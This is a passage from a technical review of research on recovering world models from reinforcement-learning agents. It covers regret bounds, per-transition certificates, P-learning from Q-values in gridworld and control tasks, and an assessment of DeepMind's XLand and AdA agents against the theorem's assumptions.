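| 10 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The procedure recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained agents, although every agent failed the worst-case premise at every depth, with a regret of 1 on some goals.

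Richens and colleagues also report that the mean error falls roughly as 1/√n, like the bound in their theorem. But n is the greatest depth at which an agent keeps its average regret to 0.04 or less, so the points on the curve come from agents with different amounts of training. For agents with the same amount of training, deeper goals soon stop reducing the error. With 10,000 steps of data, the error halves between depths 10 and 100 and then hardly changes.

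### Where the remaining error comes from

The errors at large depths are about what sampling error alone would produce. An agent that has tried a state-action pair 100 times will estimate a probability of 0.2 with a mean error of about 0.032. With 50 tries the mean error is about 0.045, and with 10 it is about 0.10. The bottom row of the table shows errors of 0.031, 0.044 and 0.104 for the corresponding agents. The procedure therefore seems to return each agent's own estimates almost exactly, with the remaining error coming from those estimates.

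This match also suggests that the averages cover only possible transitions, although the paper describes them as averages over all state-action-outcome combinations. At least 1,500 of the 2,000 transitions are impossible. An agent never observes these and correctly estimates their probability as zero, so including them should cut the average error to about a quarter. The choice of transitions also affects whether the agents outperform an empty model that sets every probability to zero. If the averages covered all 2,000 transitions, the empty model's mean error would be 0.05, lower than that of every agent trained on 3,000 steps or fewer. If they cover only the possible transitions, its mean error is at least 0.2, higher than that of every agent.

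Recovery could succeed despite the failed premise because these agents satisfied a different one. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if one measures regret against the agent's own model instead of the true environment. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is correct. These agents chose optimally according to their own models by design, so their regret measured against those models was zero or close to it.

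A small error in the model can also cause a large regret in the real environment. For example, a robot might estimate P as 0.45 when the true value is 0.5, an error of only 0.05. On the "at most k" or "more than k" goals with 50 attempts, its largest regret from choosing the wrong branch is about 0.68. With the same error and 10,000 attempts, it would choose "at most 4,750 successes", which almost never happens, and its regret would be close to 1.

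The experiment therefore shows that an observer can read a planner's model from its choices, even when the planner fails badly on some goals and so violates the premise. But the researchers built that model into the planner, so the result does not show that low average regret is enough in general. An agent trained without a model might have the same average regret but switch erratically between branches, and the procedure might then return probabilities that correspond to nothing inside the agent.

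### Small mistakes on long goals

*World Models in Pieces*, by Yikai Lu and colleagues, argues that high worst-case regret is unavoidable once goals are long enough, so a worst-case regret of 1 may not be peculiar to these agents. Its first result concerns deterministic *Markov* policies, which choose an action using only the goal and the current state. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any regret limit below 1, the policy exceeds that limit on some goal.

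The proof starts from a goal on which the policy's regret is more than γ. It then builds a longer goal that requires achieving the first one N times, returning to the starting state in between. If the policy makes the same mistake each time, its chance of achieving the longer goal is less than (1 − γ)^N times the best achievable chance. At γ = 0.1, 22 repetitions raise the regret above 0.9, and 44 raise it above 0.99.

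This argument assumes that the policy acts on the repeated goal exactly as it does on the single one. The definition of a goal-conditioned policy does not require that, since the repeated goal is a different input. The conclusion still holds for these policies, for a simpler reason. Suppose the robot has to push in the corridor and later walk when it is there again. A deterministic Markov policy takes the same action whenever the robot is in the corridor, so it never achieves this goal, while a robot with memory always can. The Markov policy therefore has a regret of 1 at depth two, without any repetition.

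The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows agents with memory, and the impossibility does not follow for them. An agent that was optimal on every goal except one, where its regret was 0.1, would satisfy the premise at δ = 0.1 for every depth. The repetition argument still shows how quickly errors compound when an agent keeps making them, which is a good reason, though not a proof, to expect trained agents to fail a worst-case premise on long goals.

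### A certificate for one transition

Lu and colleagues conclude that one should assess an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their algorithm takes as inputs the agent's policy, the transition to test, an alternative first action, the number of attempts m, a tolerance δ below 0.5, and the true probability P. Applied to the robot's door with m = 50 and δ = 0.1, it works as follows:

1. Start with the widest possible range for P, from 0 to 1.
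2. For each r from 0 to 49, offer the robot an either-or goal: push first and then get through the door *exactly r times* in 50 attempts, or walk first and then get through *exactly r + 1 times*. Record only the first action.
3. If the robot pushes, lower the top of the range to (r + 1)/(m + 1 − δ(m − r)), unless it is already lower. Store the first r at which this happens as r*.
4. If the robot walks, raise the bottom of the range to (r + 1)(1 − δ)/(m + 1 − (r + 1)δ), unless it is already higher.
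5. After the last goal, check whether the true P lies within the range. If it does, and the robot pushed at least once, certify the transition and estimate its probability as (r* + 0.5)/(m + 1).

The limits in steps 3 and 4 come from comparing the binomial probabilities of exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes, which are equal when P = (r + 1)/(m + 1). An agent whose regret is at most δ can choose the less likely branch only if that branch is at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the other. Solving this inequality for P gives the limits.

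An optimal robot walks for every r up to 24 and pushes from 25 onwards. The final range is 0.464 to 0.536, which contains 0.5, so the algorithm certifies the door and estimates its probability as 25.5/51 = 0.5. (A version of the algorithm in the paper's appendix sets r* one step lower, which would give 0.48. This looks like a slip, since the proof uses the higher value.)

For certified transitions, the error is at most

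1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The number in this formula is a goal depth in the theorem's statement, but a count of attempts in its proof. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.037 for 101 attempts. At depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, it is 0.044, compared with 0.07 for the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The first term shrinks as 1/m, faster than the older bound, but the second term does not depend on m and stays at 0.031 in this example, so the older bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 500.

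### What the certificate checks

The algorithm needs the true P only in its last step, but that step decides the outcome. If the robot's choice switches once, the algorithm certifies the door when r* is 24, 25 or 26, which correspond to estimates of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and rejects it otherwise. Certifying the door therefore means checking that the recovered probability is within about 0.02 of the true one, which takes only a subtraction when the true one is known. For transitions whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, the algorithm uses the original "at most" and "more than" goals. If the agent never picks the impossible branch, the algorithm returns the true value it was given.

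Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they need P. They suggest taking it from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, and leave a version without it to future work. The requirement is hard to avoid because an agent's choices can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A robot that wrongly behaved as if the door opened nine times in ten would switch cleanly between branches, and an observer who assumed it was competent would accept 0.9 as the true probability. A related theorem in the paper shows that if a policy has high regret on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy has low regret on them.

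The algorithm's other weakness is that it looks only at first actions. A robot that always chose the right branch, then walked into a wall forever, would be certified despite a regret of 1. The error bound would still hold for that robot, since the derivation depends only on its choice of branch. But Lu and colleagues also describe certified transitions as the ones an agent can reliably use in longer plans, which the certificate doesn't establish.

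Running the goals to the end would hardly be practical. Even an optimal robot gets exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts only 11% of the time. At r = 0, the choice is between no successes and exactly one, and each outcome has a probability of less than one in ten trillion, so no feasible number of episodes would be enough to measure regret on such a goal.

### Testing the certificate

Lu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in a random environment. As in the earlier experiment, each agent estimated a model from a random walk, here of 4,000 steps, and planned on it. Where an agent had no data, its model assumed that all next states were equally likely. The researchers then applied the algorithm to 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. These are the shares that passed:

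| Tolerance δ | m = 25 | m = 100 | m = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |

The certified transitions had much smaller errors than the others. With δ = 0.01 and m = 100, their mean error was about 0.003, below the bound of 0.0067. Without certification, the error stayed high however long the goals were.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as separating transitions that the agent has mastered from those where it relies on fragile heuristics. But these agents had no heuristics, only probability estimates from random data, and some estimates happened to be closer to the truth. With 4,000 steps, an agent tries each state-action pair about 40 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.063. At δ = 0.1 and m = 100, the certificate allows an error of up to about 0.02. About a quarter of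 the estimates would fall within that margin by chance alone, and 29% actually passed. The certified transitions have low error because they were selected for low error.

The paper also compares how far each bound lies above the actual error. With δ = 0.01 and m = 100, the gap is 0.0035 for the new bound and 0.0531 for the older one. This comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers put the same number into both formulas, although it counts attempts in one and depth in the other. With the depths matched, the older bound would be about 30% lower but still much looser than the new one. At δ = 0.15 and m = 400, the older bound is closer to the actual error, with a gap of 0.0170 against 0.0249 for the new bound.

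Further results from an "Atari-based" environment with 100 states are hard to reconcile with the theorem. With δ = 0.01, the mean error rises from 0.028 at m = 10 to 0.053 at m = 100, where the bound is at most 0.008. The bound holds for each certified transition, so the mean error of those transitions can't exceed it. Either the averages include uncertified transitions or something went wrong in the experiment, so these figures don't support the method, although the paper counts them in its favour.

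In a last demonstration, the researchers tried to show that certification predicts success on a task. They trained an agent on 30,000 random steps in a maze with 625 cells, then placed a key and a door where the algorithm had certified the transitions, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent planned short routes to the key and then the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it ran into walls and got stuck in loops. The researchers illustrate each task with a typical route and give no success rates. The amount of data could also explain the difference more simply. The random walk probably visited some parts of the maze much more than others, and an agent that plans from its own data will do better where it has more. To show that the certificate predicts anything that visit counts don't, one would have to compare the two.

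### How much a single reward reveals

The experiments so far involve agents that accept thousands of different goals, but many trained agents learn to maximise one *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much an observer could learn about the environment from such an agent's policy. It assumes that the policy is optimal, deterministic and Markov, and that the observer initially considers all possible transition functions equally likely.

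The answer, in bits, is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, the answer is 46.4 bits. It is the same for every reward function that isn't constant, and whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, a discounted sum, or a long-run average, apart from a minor condition when the period is a single step.

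The proof uses a symmetry argument. For any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ makes the second policy behave exactly as the first did. The second policy is therefore optimal in the altered environment. Because swapping labels does not change volumes in the space of environments, every policy is optimal in an equal share of that space. Harwood and colleagues also prove that ties between policies have zero probability. Each of the 5²⁰ policies is therefore equally likely to be the optimal one, and identifying it yields log₂(5²⁰) = 46.4 bits.

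This is very little information compared with a full world model. The transition function has 1,900 free parameters, so recording only whether each is above or below its median would take 1,900 bits. An observer would need the optimal policies for at least 41 reward functions to collect that much, and more if the information in those policies overlapped.

Suppose the robot is rewarded for being in the storeroom. It has four possible policies, one for each combination of actions in the two rooms, so the optimal one carries two bits of information. For each room, one bit shows which action is more likely to lead to the storeroom. An observer who learns that pushing is best in the corridor would raise the expected value of P from 1/2 to 2/3, but P could still take almost any value. The result is therefore consistent with Richens and colleagues' finding that an optimal policy for immediate goals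 does not bound any single transition probability.

For trained agents the figure is only a rough guide. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies and policies with memory to future work, and a policy that is good but not optimal might reveal less. The figure also assumes that the observer starts with a uniform prior, which gives zero probability to environments where several actions have the same effect. Such actions are common in environments that people design, as when a robot is boxed in by walls, and the agent's arbitrary choice between them provides no information about the dynamics.

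Besides an agent's choices, an observer can use its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Many agents compute these estimates even when trained without a model, and in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover transition probabilities from them.

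## Value-learning agents in Reacher, MountainCar and FourRooms

A *Q-value* is an agent's estimate of the total reward it can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Many agents choose the action with the highest Q-value. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies their value by a *discount factor* γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after a delay of one step and 0.81 after two.

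A *model-free* agent learns Q-values by trial and error without estimating a transition function, unlike the planners in the 20-state environments. Letcher and colleagues ask when such an agent's Q-values still determine the transition function.

### Why one goal may not be enough

In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the best achievable value of a position depends only on its distance from the exit. Two positions at the same distance have the same value, so an action's Q-value isn't enough to determine which of them it leads to.

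*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) introduced value equivalence, a concept that covers such cases. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same result when used to recompute a state's value from the rewards and values that follow it. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that a value-equivalent model can be much simpler than the environment, since it can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task. Competence at a single task therefore doesn't require a full world model.

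Suppose that the robot's building has a third room, an office, which also opens onto the corridor, and that the robot can now walk reliably between adjoining rooms. The corridor also has a lever with an unknown effect. The robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving in its goal room, which ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, these are the values of landing in each room after pulling the lever:

| Goal | Lands in corridor | Lands in storeroom | Lands in office |
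|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Storeroom | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Office | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the lever always has the same effect, and its Q-value is 0.9 when the corridor is the goal, it leads to the storeroom or the office. If its Q-value is also 0.81 when the storeroom is the goal, it must lead to the office.

If the effect is random, the Q-value is the average of the values in a row, weighted by the probabilities of the three outcomes. Say the lever leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 0.3, sends it to the storeroom with probability 0.5, and sends it to the office with probability 0.2. With the storeroom as the goal, the Q-value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.932. But a lever that left the robot in the corridor with probability 0.68 and sent it to the storeroom with probability 0.32 would have the same Q-value.

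Using the corridor as a second goal resolves this. Its Q-value is 0.93, which is possible only if the chance of staying put is 0.3. Since the probabilities sum to one, the two Q-values together mean that the chance of reaching the storeroom must be 0.5 and the chance of reaching the office must be 0.2.

### How many goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions are those that give two states the same value, as the corridor goal does. Unfortunately, goals that reward a single state are among the most common in practice. Adding random noise to each state's reward breaks the ties.

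In a stochastic environment, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, fewer goals are enough: N − 1 if the researcher knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 if not. The lever has three known outcomes, so two goals were enough.

Varying the policy or the discount factor instead of the goal doesn't generally help to distinguish between different transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms that the robot can never leave, and that these rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step. If the three rooms are equally likely, the expected reward is 1 per step. It is also 1 if the robot reaches the first and last rooms with probability 0.5 each. No choice of discount factor or later actions distinguishes these two cases.

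All of this assumes exact Q-values. In a deterministic environment, small errors do no harm, because the method picks the next state whose values match the agent's Q-values most closely. It picks correctly as long as the total error over all goals, for any state and action, stays below Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest difference between the values of landing in two different states, again totalled over goals. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γm instead of dividing, but the proof gives this version.)

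Errors matter more in stochastic environments. If the lever's Q-value for the corridor goal were 0.94 instead of 0.93, the estimated chance of staying put would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in all the paper's experiments, an error of 0.01 would be enough to change the estimate from never staying to always staying.

### P-learning

Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts Q-values until they fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues reverse this with *P-learning*, which holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until it fits them. It repeats four steps:

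1. Choose a goal, a state and an action.
2. Use the candidate model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward in that state to γ times the agent's own estimate of the state's value.
4. Compare the sum with the agent's Q-value for the original action, and adjust the model to reduce the gap.

The method needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function, but no further data from the environment.

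Letcher and colleagues prove that, when the goals leave several models possible, the simplest version of P-learning converges to the solution closest to its initial guess. Suppose we have only the lever's Q-value of 0.932 for the storeroom goal, and start from the guess that the lever does nothing. P-learning then returns "probabilities" of about 1.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for the corridor, storeroom and office. These reproduce the Q-value exactly, but they don't sum to one and barely differ from the guess. A variant of the method enforces valid probabilities, but it can't supply the information missing from the goals.

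### FourRooms

FourRooms is a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms, in which an agent has four actions. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate Q-values in three versions of it, using ten random seeds for each. They then used the recovered models to plan for two new tasks, each with a target to reach and one or more cells to avoid.

| Version | Dynamics | Training goals | Return when planning in the recovered model | Help given to the extraction |
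|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Each action moves the agent one cell | 1 | Optimal | Each action has one outcome; rewards include random noise |
| Windy | The agent goes the chosen way half the time, and 90° to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal | The agent stays put or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room; the rest are deterministic | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal | Probabilities are valid |

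The last column matters a great deal. An earlier draft of the paper also used a deterministic gridworld, which *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on the same work, describes as four rooms with 68 cells. Perfect recovery there took 40 goals. Plans made in the recovered model were suboptimal with 35 goals and dangerous with 30. The fall from 40 goals to one probably comes from the noise in the rewards and from specifying that every action has a single outcome. In the windy version, the extraction has five candidate cells for each action, so in theory N − 1 = 4 goals should be about enough.

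Recovery with 20 goals in the teleporting version is more surprising, since the general theorem requires 68. However, only 16 of the 272 state-action pairs have random outcomes. In one of the two test tasks, the agent must also avoid the teleporting cells, so a plan for that task could be close to optimal even if the model had the wrong destinations for those cells. All ten runs took their goals from the same random ordering, and a different ordering might require more or fewer goals.

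### Reacher

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints and a reach of two units. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, which determine the fingertip's position. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip within 0.2 units of one of four points, each one unit from the centre in a different direction. For continuous environments with rewards of this kind, their theorem requires goals that cover the whole state space, and four position goals fall far short of that.

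The agents' Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. The paper doesn't explain the contrast in detail. A likely reason is that P-learning depends on whether Q-values are consistent from one step to the next, which they can be even when all of them are wrong. If every estimate were 0.1 too high, the two sides of the comparison in step 4 would be off by 0.1 and 0.099 at γ = 0.99, leaving a mismatch of 0.001.

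The researchers then computed policies inside the extracted model for three goals the agent had never trained on: a fingertip position at the arm's full reach, a particular pair of joint angles, and an angular velocity of 2 in both joints. All three policies came close to the best achievable return in the real simulator. The velocity result is the most striking because the agent's rewards had depended only on position.

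They also compared 42 network shapes, from one layer of 32 units to six layers of 2,048, with ten seeds for each. The models extracted from networks with higher return on the training goals were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error (the linear correlation was −0.82). Planning in these models also tended to earn higher return on the unseen goals, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between training-goal and unseen-goal return.

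These correlations are weaker evidence about competence than they look. The agent's choices and the extracted model come from the same Q-values, so anything that makes the Q-values more coherent, such as a larger network, will tend to improve both.

### MountainCar

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity. One agent learned to reach four positions, and the model extracted from it had a normalised error of 0.0067. Planning in that model worked for unseen goals, such as reaching the hilltop without exceeding a speed of 0.05.

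Letcher and colleagues trained a second agent to reach four velocities instead. The normalised difference between the two extracted models was 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than their error of 0.0072 relative to the true dynamics. They suggest that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model, and that training on goals involving a few variables may be enough to encode the dynamics of all the variables connected to them.

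The small difference between the two models can also be read less favorably. If they had made unrelated errors of about 0.007 each, they would have differed by about 0.014. The actual difference was roughly 80 times smaller, so they must have made almost the same errors. Some feature of the environment could have caused these shared errors, but the extraction method is also an obvious possible cause, since it was the same for both.

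### How much the extraction method contributes

For Reacher and MountainCar, P-learning represents the next state as the current state plus a change. The change starts close to zero, so the initial guess is that the state will stay almost the same. This is a sensible guess for physical systems, but it comes from the researchers rather than the agent.

Where the search starts could strongly affect the result. In Reacher, four goals give four equations for the four numbers that describe the next state. Such equations can have several solutions, and a search that starts at the current state will tend to find a nearby one. Adamczyk (2025) had earlier proposed this restriction to nearby states explicitly, in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*. The paper showed that one value function narrows the next state to a set of candidates with the right value, and suggested shrinking the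 set by using more value functions or by assuming that the next state is close to the current one.

A model that predicts no movement may also score well. MountainCar positions span 1.8 units, while velocities run from −0.07 to 0.07 units per step. If positions and velocities are spread evenly, predicting that the car stays where it is gives a mean squared error in position of about 0.0016, or 0.6% of the variance in position. Letcher and colleagues don't say how they normalise their errors. If they divide by the variance of the state, the extracted model's 0.0067 is no better than the score of the no-movement model, but if they divide by the size of the movements, it is far better than the no-movement model's score of 1.

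Other evidence suggests that the models do capture movement. *Extracting World Models From Q-values* reports an unnormalised error of 0.00013 for a MountainCar agent with five goals. The motionless model's error, averaged over position and velocity, is about 0.0008, six times as large. Planning is an even better test, because no planner could find a route up the hill in a model where the car never moves.

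But planning doesn't isolate the agent's contribution either. In Reacher, the extraction sampled angular velocities only between −1 and 1, yet the resulting model supported plans for reaching a velocity of 2. The model was extrapolating at such speeds, so its success there must depend partly on the form of the extraction network and the regularity of the arm's physics, as well as on the Q-values.

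The comparison of 42 network shapes is the paper's best control. The extraction method was the same throughout, so the differences in accuracy must come from the agents. The researchers also extracted models at 20 points during training and found a strong correlation between return and accuracy over time. However, a rank correlation shows only the order of the models, so even the worst could have been fairly accurate. Measuring how much accuracy the method provides by itself would require running it on an untrained network and comparing the result with the motionless model, but the paper reports neither baseline. Training an agent in a simulator with altered physics and checking whether the extracted model has the altered physics too would be even more informative.

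### Accurate values and competent behaviour

The theorems about competence assume low regret, while those of Letcher and colleagues assume accurate Q-values for a known policy, which need not be good. A robot that moved at random but correctly estimated the rewards of doing so could satisfy their conditions while failing at most goals. Conversely, an agent can act optimally with inaccurate Q-values, as long as the best action always has the highest Q-value.

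In these experiments, the link to competence therefore depends on how the agents were trained. The researchers trained every agent to make each Q-value agree with the reward and estimated value one step later, using transitions from the real environment. P-learning solves the same equation for the transitions. Recovering a model this way may therefore reflect this form of training more than what competence requires. Testing agents that learned values from the total reward of whole episodes, with no step-by-step comparison, would help separate the two explanations.

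The experiments also leave the competence premise largely untested. The paper measures the Reacher and MountainCar agents' return on at most a handful of training goals, each naming a single target. The agents have no input for an either-or goal or a sequence of sub-goals, so measuring their regret on the diagnostic goals would require retraining them. The networks may have learned about more than the four goals listed, because training included hindsight experience replay, which usually relabels past attempts with goals the agent happened to reach.

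The results also do not show that an agent uses the recovered model. Letcher and colleagues describe success on unseen goals as a hidden capability of the agent, but the agent only supplied the Q-values. A separate algorithm extracted the model, and another planned with it. On its own, the Reacher agent still could not have pursued a target velocity.

P-learning needs the agent's reward function and its internal value estimates (Q-values), whereas the recovery procedures for the 20-state environments needed only the agent's choices. Many agents don't learn Q-values. The theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, and for continuous environments with random dynamics it covers only policies that ignore the goal. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested P-learning in very large finite environments. According to the earlier draft, training a world model from scratch is more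 efficient for someone who just wants the model and can collect data from the environment.

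## XLand agents trained on procedurally generated worlds

The competence premise covers a wide range of goals, but the agents in the previous section pursued only a handful of targets each. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind aimed for much greater breadth by training agents on huge numbers of computer-generated tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D space with realistic physics. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand.

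### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task has three parts. The *world* is the starting layout: terrain with ramps and raised floors, movable objects and the players' positions. The *game* gives each player a goal. The *co-players* are other agents, each with its own policy.

Goals are made of conditions on the current state, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the yellow cube is near the black pyramid". Conditions joined with "and" form an option, and a goal can have several options joined with "or". The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step when its goal is met. An episode lasts 900 steps (two minutes). The agent sees a first-person image and its own goal, but not its reward or the co-players' goals.

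The final agent trained on 700,000 games. Its training program kept generating new tasks and used only those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point.

### What the 2021 agents could do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, which combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven co-players. Since the achievable reward varies between tasks, they divided the agent's reward by the reward of the best mixture of agents they had trained. The agent scored above zero on 95% of the tasks, at least 0.82 on 90% of them and at least 1.12 on half. The tasks on which it scored zero appear to have been impossible. Most required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put an object out of reach.

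The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand. On these, the agent earned 585 of a possible 900 on average, which is at least 65% of the best achievable total. It scored nothing on several. In one type of task, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and stayed trapped; the training worlds contained no traps. Another type required several ramps in a row. In a third, a co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it onto a particular floor. After 30 minutes of extra training on an easy version of that task, the agent succeeded consistently, so the task was possible.

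### Hidden rules and repeated trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended the environment to XLand 2.0 and trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) in it. XLand 2.0 adds *production rules*, which replace some objects with others when a condition holds. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple pyramid when they come close together. The agent may see all of a task's rules, parts of them or none.

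The program generates a task by picking a goal and then adding a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can destroy something the agent needs. The main training pool contained 25 billion tasks.

The agent has to experiment to discover hidden rules, so it gets several *trials* of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Training episodes had one to six trials, and test episodes had up to 13. The network's weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement between trials has to come from memory.

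Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out generated tasks and 58 tasks written by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. They calculated each score by dividing AdA's reward in the last trial by the best last-trial reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA's scores improved on over 80% of the generated tasks when it had more trials. They usually report the 20th percentile, the score that AdA matches or exceeds on 80% of tasks.

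A hundred people also played the 30 single-player tasks, after practising on 23 others. The median score rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the human players, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a task called "Spacer tool", but neither AdA nor its fine-tuned copy could. The task involves two objects that vanish if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them together with a third object. AdA solved a delicate assembly task that the human players could not solve.

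### Open versions and later agents

XLand is not public, and training AdA took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open version on a flat grid that runs at millions of steps per second. It keeps the production rules, up to 18 per task, and moves the objects to new random positions at every reset.

The researchers' own agent, a much simpler design than AdA, scored far below the best possible result when given 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks, especially at the 20th percentile. On the most varied set of tasks, it was still well short of optimal after a trillion training steps. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals, even in the simplest set, where no task needs a chain of rules. A premise about all goals would require competence on unfamiliar kinds of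 goal, and training on a million tasks doesn't guarantee that.

Other researchers have since used the open version as a testbed. *XLand-100B* (2024) turned it into a large training dataset, and *ARM-FM* (2025) evaluated agents on 1,000 of its medium-difficulty tasks. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most useful development for measuring competence because it computes the exact sequence of sub-goals that solves each task.

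Two studies trained smaller agents to adapt within an episode, as AdA does. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) used Frozen Lake, a grid with holes that the agent must avoid. The agent closed 55% of the gap between acting at random and always winning. This figure understates its competence if no agent could always win without first learning the map. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), an agent often went straight to a reward after finding it once, and it also discovered shortcuts.

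### Checking the premise clause by clause

Neither of the DeepMind agents satisfies the assumptions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues:

| Assumption | 2021 agents | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state | No, only a first-person view | No, and rules are often hidden |
| Transition probabilities are fixed | Within a task, except that co-players react to past events | Within a single-player task, but rules differ between tasks |
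| Every state is reachable from every other | Roughly, in the training worlds | No, because rules can destroy objects |
| Goals can be joined in sequence and with "or" | "Or" only | Neither |
| Goals have a depth above 1 | No | No |
| Regret is relative to the true optimum | No, relative to the best known agents | No, relative to a fine-tuned copy |

Relaxing one assumption often means violating another. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents with partial observation, but only for goals without a time limit, and every XLand task has a time limit. Treating a task's rules as part of the state would put all the tasks in a single fixed environment, but some states would then be unreachable from others, because the agent can't move between tasks with different rules.

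One experiment by Stooke and colleagues comes close to testing goals in sequence. On 500 simple tasks, they changed the goal partway through the episode, and the agent did almost exactly as well as if it had started over with the second goal. In a true sequence, though, the agent would know both goals from the start and might have to plan for the second while pursuing the first, for example by saving an object it would need later.

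XLand scores also differ from the theorem's regret, which depends on how likely the agent is to achieve its goal at all, because XLand rewards an agent for each step on which the goal holds. Suppose the best agent always reaches its goal after 100 of the 900 steps and earns 800. An agent that always takes 500 steps earns 400, a normalised score of 0.5, but its regret is zero. An agent that takes 100 steps but succeeds only half the time also scores 0.5, and its regret is 0.5. A normalised score therefore can't be converted into a value of δ without more information.

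### The depth of one task

"Wrong pair disappears" is one of the hand-written tasks for AdA. The goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from existing objects, for example when the agent brings object A near object B. Another hidden rule destroys objects needed to make the cube.

AdA receives the goal "eventually hold a black cube", which has a depth of one. The theorem's error bound is meaningless at this depth. A composite goal that spelled out the solution would have a depth of three: "hold A, then bring it near B, then hold the black cube", or the same with A and B swapped. Counted the same way, the longest chains in AdA's generated tasks, which have four rules, have a depth of nine. Counting only one sub-goal per rule, plus the final goal, gives five.

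These depths would be too small to estimate the probabilities of random events precisely. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a regret of 0.1, the error bound at depth nine is 0.26. But production rules are deterministic, and the bound is zero for events that are certain or impossible. In principle, a single either-or goal of depth three would be enough to reveal a rule: "turn left, then bring A near B, then see a black cube appear, or turn right, then bring A near B, then see no black cube appear." One branch always succeeds and the other always fails, so an agent that knows the rule and has any regret below 1 must choose the branch that succeeds.

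AdA has no input for goals of this form, so nobody could measure its regret on them without retraining it. This is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem than short chains of rules.

### What the percentiles imply about regret

The percentiles give only a rough upper limit on average regret, even if we ignore the difference between XLand scores and the theorem's regret. The 2021 agent scored at least 1.12 on half of the test tasks, so its regret relative to the reference agents was zero on those tasks. It scored at least 0.82 on the next 40%, where its regret was at most 0.18. On the lowest 10%, its regret could have been as high as 1. Its average regret was therefore at most 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.17.

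However, a score of 1.12 means the agent beat the reference, so the reference was not optimal. If the true optimum were twice the reference score on every task, the same percentiles would guarantee only that average regret was below about 0.56.

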